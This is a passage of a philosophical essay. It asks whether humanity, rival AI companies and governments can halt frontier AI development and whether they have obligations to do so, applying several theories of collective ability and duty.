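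Lawford-Smith's 2012 account is about organised groups, so strictly it doesn't cover humanity. To extend it, we have to ask whether any member faces a danger like that of the German soldiers, whom she considers unable to plan a coup. A company that stops developing frontier AI may lose its lead, its investors or its chief executive, but these are ordinary business risks. The answer could change if a government forced researchers to work on a secret project and imprisoned or killed those who refused. On her view, those researchers would be unable to refrain, so humanity might be unable to halt. But it would be more natural to say that the officials who gave the orders were refusing to do their part.

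On her 2015 account the claim is ill-formed, because there is no good way to say what humanity's trying would involve. This is more convincing for "humanity can solve climate change", where nobody knows which of many possible efforts to imagine. For a halt, we know to imagine each developer trying not to train a more capable system. Her supermarket example, also a case of joint necessity made up of omissions, suggests a similar reading, because she accepts reading a claim about "the customers" as a claim about each of them. If we read "humanity can refrain" this way, it is well-formed and true.

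Albertzart would say that humanity has at most a potentiality to halt, because it can't act jointly. Governments can act jointly, and the American and Chinese governments presumably have the general ability to carry out a halt with a suitable partner. But neither has the specific ability while the other is unwilling. She also allows for iterated abilities, which fit what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", or giving ourselves the option of restraint in case we get stronger evidence that we need it. Two governments that can't carry out a halt today may well be able to set up inspections that would let them do so later.

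Whether humanity could still halt frontier AI is unclear under Pinkert's definition. One half of his condition is easy to meet, since under joint necessity each frontier developer can see that there will be no halt unless it stops. The other half requires exactly one pattern to stand out, and at least two do: stopping at the level of the best public model and stopping at the level of the best internal one. This shouldn't matter much, because a developer that stops at the lower limit also respects the higher one. Under Pinkert's definition, a group is also able if one first step stands out, such as a meeting between the American and Chinese leaders, and the relevant people believe that it would make a halt possible. Outsiders can't tell whether the leaders believe this.

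A halt may be feasible on Stemplowska's account, even though she denies that three billion people could all touch their noses on a given day. Most people don't need to know that they are supposed to take part in a halt, because they will refrain from developing frontier AI anyway. A halt is closer to her example of ending child prostitution, which may be feasible although some of those involved don't want it to end. Developers also differ from Estlund's two doctors, Slice and Patch, because rival companies and governments can talk to each other whenever they like. Stemplowska assumes that the doctors can't communicate, and she says that if Slice had a way of bringing Patch to the hospital, Slice should not go golfing.

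On her account, a group of developers can still lack the ability to halt. She requires that the whole group be likely to succeed, which she assumes means a probability of at least 50 per cent. If each developer had a 95 per cent chance of refraining even under the best incentives, the group would fall below that threshold once there were fourteen developers. She also accepts that someone who cares only about doing a certain thing may be unable to refrain from it. If such a person controlled a frontier developer, an unenforced halt would not be feasible. But she thinks such people are hard to imagine, and someone who refuses every offer because he thinks a halt would be morally wrong is still able to stop.

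### "Nobody will stop, so we can't"

Competition between companies, distrust between the US and China, and politicians' little interest in a halt are good reasons to expect that AI won't be halted. People often cite them as reasons we can't halt it, but they don't show that humanity is unable to, because the competitors and the politicians are part of humanity. Collins wants her account to rule out this kind of excuse.

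For a smaller group, though, other people's unwillingness can be a real obstacle. A company that says "we can't halt frontier AI, because our rivals won't stop" may be right that it can't do so alone. That doesn't mean the company and its rivals can't halt it together, or that the company can't stop its own training.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the obstacle is people's failure to understand the threat, not that humanity never controls new technologies. This explanation doesn't treat unwillingness as inability, but it is too simple. A government could understand the argument and disagree with it. It could also accept that the danger is real and still race to build superintelligence, because it thinks a rival's would be even more dangerous than its own.

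Present unwillingness to halt frontier AI is also weak evidence of future unwillingness. Carlsmith thinks that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that there are many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale when will is strong. Carlsmith also complains that people who reject restraint in every case are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" if survival requires restraint. Opponents can reply that such a situation is too unlikely to plan for, but they would then have to defend a claim about risk instead of saying that a halt is impossible.

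### "Each of us could if the others did, so we can"

The opposite mistake is to infer that a group can bring about a halt because each member could do so if all the others stopped. Suppose five companies each truthfully say, "We could bring about a halt if all the others stopped." "All the others" includes every developer that might pass the frontier, and there may be fifteen besides these five. The five can then bring about a halt only if they can stop the fifteen or count on them to hold back.

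Even when the group includes everyone who matters, the inference may show that the group can act without showing that it will. Collins could say that the three friends in Lawford-Smith's example can push the broken-down car even though two of them refuse to help. That would not give the third friend a reason to push alone, or the driver a reason to expect to get home. Similarly, a government told that "humanity can halt AI" would be unwise to stop its own developers on that basis and assume that the rest of the world will follow.

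Conditional promises may also be incompatible. Suppose the US would join a halt only if it could keep its controls on chip exports, and China would join only if the US lifted them. Each could truthfully say that it would stop on the right terms, but no terms would satisfy both. Since either could give way, they are unwilling rather than unable to halt. But anyone who just counts the governments prepared to stop on some terms will overestimate the chance of a halt.

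Another risk is that every developer waits for the others to stop first. Lawford-Smith points out that people don't always have to decide at the same moment, and that someone may join in after seeing others contribute. Developers could therefore stop for one month at a time and renew the halt only if inspectors confirmed that the others had stopped too. A developer that found itself alone would then lose one month instead of two years.

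### Can believing in inability make it true?

If a government thinks its rival is sure to race, it has more reason to race too. In the illustration with two governments, each did better to hold back only if it thought there was more than a 46 per cent chance that the other would. A confident announcement that China or the US will never stop can push both governments' estimates below that threshold.

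On Collins's definition, such pessimism makes a halt less likely but doesn't affect people's ability to bring one about. On Albertzart's and Pinkert's accounts it can remove that ability, because they make ability depend on other people's willingness or on members' beliefs. Collins's description seems better, because it is odd to say that two governments have lost an ability when all that happened was a speech, and a reassuring phone call could undo the damage.

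Over a longer time, however, pessimism can cause an enforcing coalition to lose the ability to halt frontier AI, and this should count as a loss of ability on every account. People who think a halt is impossible have little reason to prepare for one by registering chips or training inspectors. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year. A secret project with 0.3 per cent of the leaders' computing power would need 25 months to reach the frontier as it stood when the halt began, so a coalition that had lost track of that much computing power could still maintain a two-year halt. If the coalition waited until it had lost track of 1 per cent, the project would need only 20 months, and the halt would fail even if every member was by then fully committed to it.

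None of this justifies exaggerating what people can do. Carlsmith worries that badly planned efforts at restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Someone who believes a halt would be easy may not do the work that would make it possible.

### What would follow for obligations

Nobody ought to bring about a halt unless its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and Amodei, for one, thinks they wouldn't. The rest of this paragraph assumes they would. If Albertzart is right that humanity lacks the ability to bring about a halt, "ought implies can" rules out an obligation on humanity to do so. If Lawford-Smith's 2015 account is right, there is nothing that could have such an obligation. If Pinkert is right that people can have a joint obligation only if they are jointly able to meet it, we don't know whether humanity has this one.

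The accounts on which the claim is true don't establish an obligation either. Collins accepts the ability but denies the obligation, because humanity can't make decisions. Her argument that a demand on all of us would overestimate each person's powers is weaker for AI than for climate change. If the giant loudspeaker in her example said "nobody is to train a more capable AI system", every listener could obey, most of them without changing what they do. But that order also works as an instruction to each person, so there is little reason to add an obligation on humanity as a whole. Schwenkenbecher could accept a weak collective obligation, in which the best thing we could do together determines what each of us should do. Since she treats joint ability as a matter of degree, she could also say that if success is very unlikely, humanity has too little of it to support an obligation.

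States and companies can make decisions, and each can stop its own training runs. Their obligations depend partly on how we describe the goal. If the goal is a halt, every developer has to stop for it to succeed. Lawford-Smith's rule then requires a developer to stop unless it reasonably believes that at least one other won't. In December 2026 every developer can reasonably believe that, so none breaks the rule by carrying on. But if the goal is to slow AI down, each developer that stops may help a little. Slowing AI is therefore an incremental good, and for such goods her rule requires each developer to do its share whatever the others do. The exception is a careful developer whose withdrawal would give the lead to a careless one, since stopping might then do harm.

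Under Aas's requirement of readiness, developers can't excuse one another simply by all carrying on. Each ought to be ready to stop once it is sure enough that the others will, and this includes being ready to help them become sure. A company that says it would stop if its rivals did, but lobbies against every form of inspection, isn't ready in this sense.

Governments, unlike companies, can make other developers stop. No government can do this for the whole world, so none has an obligation to halt frontier AI alone, but governments can begin talks, register chips and agree on how inspections would work. An international body with the power to inspect data centres would be the kind of group that *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* is about, one that doesn't exist yet, and states are best placed to create it. Within a state, these duties fall mainly on the people who can carry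 them out. Lawford-Smith notes that "Australia" might mean its citizens, its parliament or only its prime minister, and ordinary citizens can't sign a treaty.

No individual has an obligation to halt frontier AI, because no individual can. Most people already meet the main requirement of a halt, since they don't train frontier models. They may also have a duty to take easy steps that could help, such as asking a candidate for parliament where she stands on a halt. Employees of AI companies can do more. An engineer who resigns alone may change nothing, since the company can hire someone else, but she can tell her colleagues that she would stop if enough of them did. If a halt were already in force and she learned that her employer was secretly breaking it, she might be able to end the training run on her own by reporting it to the inspectors.
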